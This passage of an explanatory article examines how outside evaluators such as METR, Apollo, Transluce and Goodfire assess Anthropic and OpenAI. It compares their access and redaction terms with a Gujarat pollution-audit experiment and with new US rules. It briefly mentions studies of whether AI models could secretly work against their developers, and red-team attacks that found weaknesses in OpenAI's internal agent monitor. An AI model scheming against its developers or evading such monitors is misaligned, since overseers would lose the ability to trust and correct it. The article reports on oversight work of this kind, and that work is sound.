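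Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report one. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not just a result of the researchers finding more honest people. Factories under the new system cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters.

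The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories got nearly all of them at once. A smoke reading is also much easier to check than a judgement about an AI model. An engineer can return to a chimney with an instrument, while a second evaluator would need the same unreleased model, the same data and probably several weeks. Gujarat's auditors could write down a false number, but an AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to soften the wording of a finding or postpone an awkward question until the next evaluation.

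### METR's desks at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is someone from an outside organisation who works inside an AI company with employee-like access and publishes findings. Anthropic announced the first such team on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The assessors cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

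Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, but not what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money.

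METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest, needs the company's approval before it publishes, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers Ines's area. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also means SecureBio is writing its review while Anthropic decides whether to move it to a higher tier.

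Editorial control was disputed until shortly before the announcement. In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still asking for strict control on October 5. One of the two said Anthropic's position had softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

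On November 5, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which it had spent about 11 weeks examining. The project began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

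Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and both favor cutting the details, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the company would have cut the evidence for safety reasons alone.

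METR still published a conclusion unfavorable to Anthropic two weeks before the company's shares began trading. It wrote that Anthropic's public Risk Report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration" that was under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An employee with $2 million in Anthropic shares would have found it harder to publish the same criticism.

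### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
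- Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish findings.

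These projects are useful, but outside assessors usually have less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which staff they meet. Mother Jones isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the magazine's account.

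The limits on conversations matter most to someone like Ines. If she worked at OpenAI and wanted to tell Apollo about her score of 57%, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before they could talk in any depth, unless she was on a list of approved staff. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. After the October dismissals, an employee with doubts might well decide not to approach an assessor.

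OpenAI answers that the industry has no standards for this kind of assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's staff will be assessing a company that might one day make them rich, although Goodfire's refusal is decent evidence that they can resist that incentive.

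| | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of an in-house risk team, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and staff, which vary by assessor; no Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute cuts in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain how cuts affect its findings |
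| Delay | No publicly stated right to delay | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto over publication | None | None over Apollo's report as a whole, but limits on using staff conversations; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | METR takes no money, but uses free tokens | METR takes no money; Apollo normally charges a market fee; little is public about the others |
| Who can end it | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | Apollo's and Transluce's terms expire within months, and OpenAI has to agree to any extension |

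The companies METR assesses pay nothing towards its work, so it is more independent of company money than the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid from a common fund. Neither company has adopted the other main features of the experiment. Both choose their own assessors, whereas the researchers in Gujarat assigned them at random. No independent team routinely repeats a sample of the assessors' tests, and heavy redactions would make that difficult, nor does anyone pay assessors more for accuracy.

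In an AI version of the experiment, companies would pay into a fund, a public body would assign a qualified evaluator to each major model, and a second evaluator would repeat some of the work. This would be harder to carry out than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and few organisations can test them. A random draw from a pool of four might send a specialist in deception to assess a biology risk. Companies would also worry about an evaluator who learned OpenAI's secrets and went to Anthropic a month later. In the autumn talks, companies and evaluators discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

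### Do outsiders know enough, and soon enough?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and colleagues argue for going further. They say outsiders can't reliably judge whether AI companies' safety and security claims are true, although people expect independent checks on company accounts, food and consumer products. Publishing more documents won't solve this, they argue, because some of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They conclude that auditors need deep, secure access to private information and should examine a company's practices as well as its models.

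Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. OpenAI's short, separately scoped projects look closer to the lowest level than METR's team at Anthropic does.

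One objection to relying on outside evaluators is that they know less than the staff and arrive late. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. An employee who had run the original tests would have known where to look, but the investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

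Reviews also take time. METR published its criticism of the February Risk Report on May 8, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in between.

Embedding assessors should shorten that delay, but six of them can't read everything that a company of about 5,300 employees produces. Each would have to cover roughly 880 people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, so he has an interest in more testing, but the staffing ratio supports his point.

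Outsiders can still find things that insiders have missed. One METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. These evaluators had a narrow target and enough time, and their job was to break something that other people had built. An insider might do this less well against a monitor designed by friends.

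Long stays could bring some of that loyalty back. An assessor who spends a year in Anthropic's offices, uses its tools and likes the people will pick up some of their assumptions, much as in-house testers do. Rotating assessors would help, but each newcomer would need months to learn where to find the important information. A company probably needs both in-house testers who know the model well and outsiders who are freer to report what the testers found. That works only if the two groups can talk freely, and California's SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator.

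### What companies have promised, and what Illinois requires

On September 29, 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but it includes no details on how evaluators should work, who should choose them or what they may publish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company can still ignore it if it accepts some embarrassment.

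The administration has since set deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company in a hurry could hire an auditor that is easy to work with and negotiate the details of the audit later.

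OpenAI has already said that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. They may well satisfy the accord's wording, though none is an audit in the ordinary sense.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking for stricter conditions under which evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and are protected from retaliation. Protection from retaliation would matter even to an evaluator who holds no shares in the company and takes no fee from it, because the company can still leave her out of the next round of evaluations.

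Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. From then on, a company that receives a harsh audit can't avoid the next one by not inviting an auditor. But the improvement may be small if the company can still pick a gentler auditor. Audits were also compulsory under Gujarat's old system, in which companies chose their own auditors.
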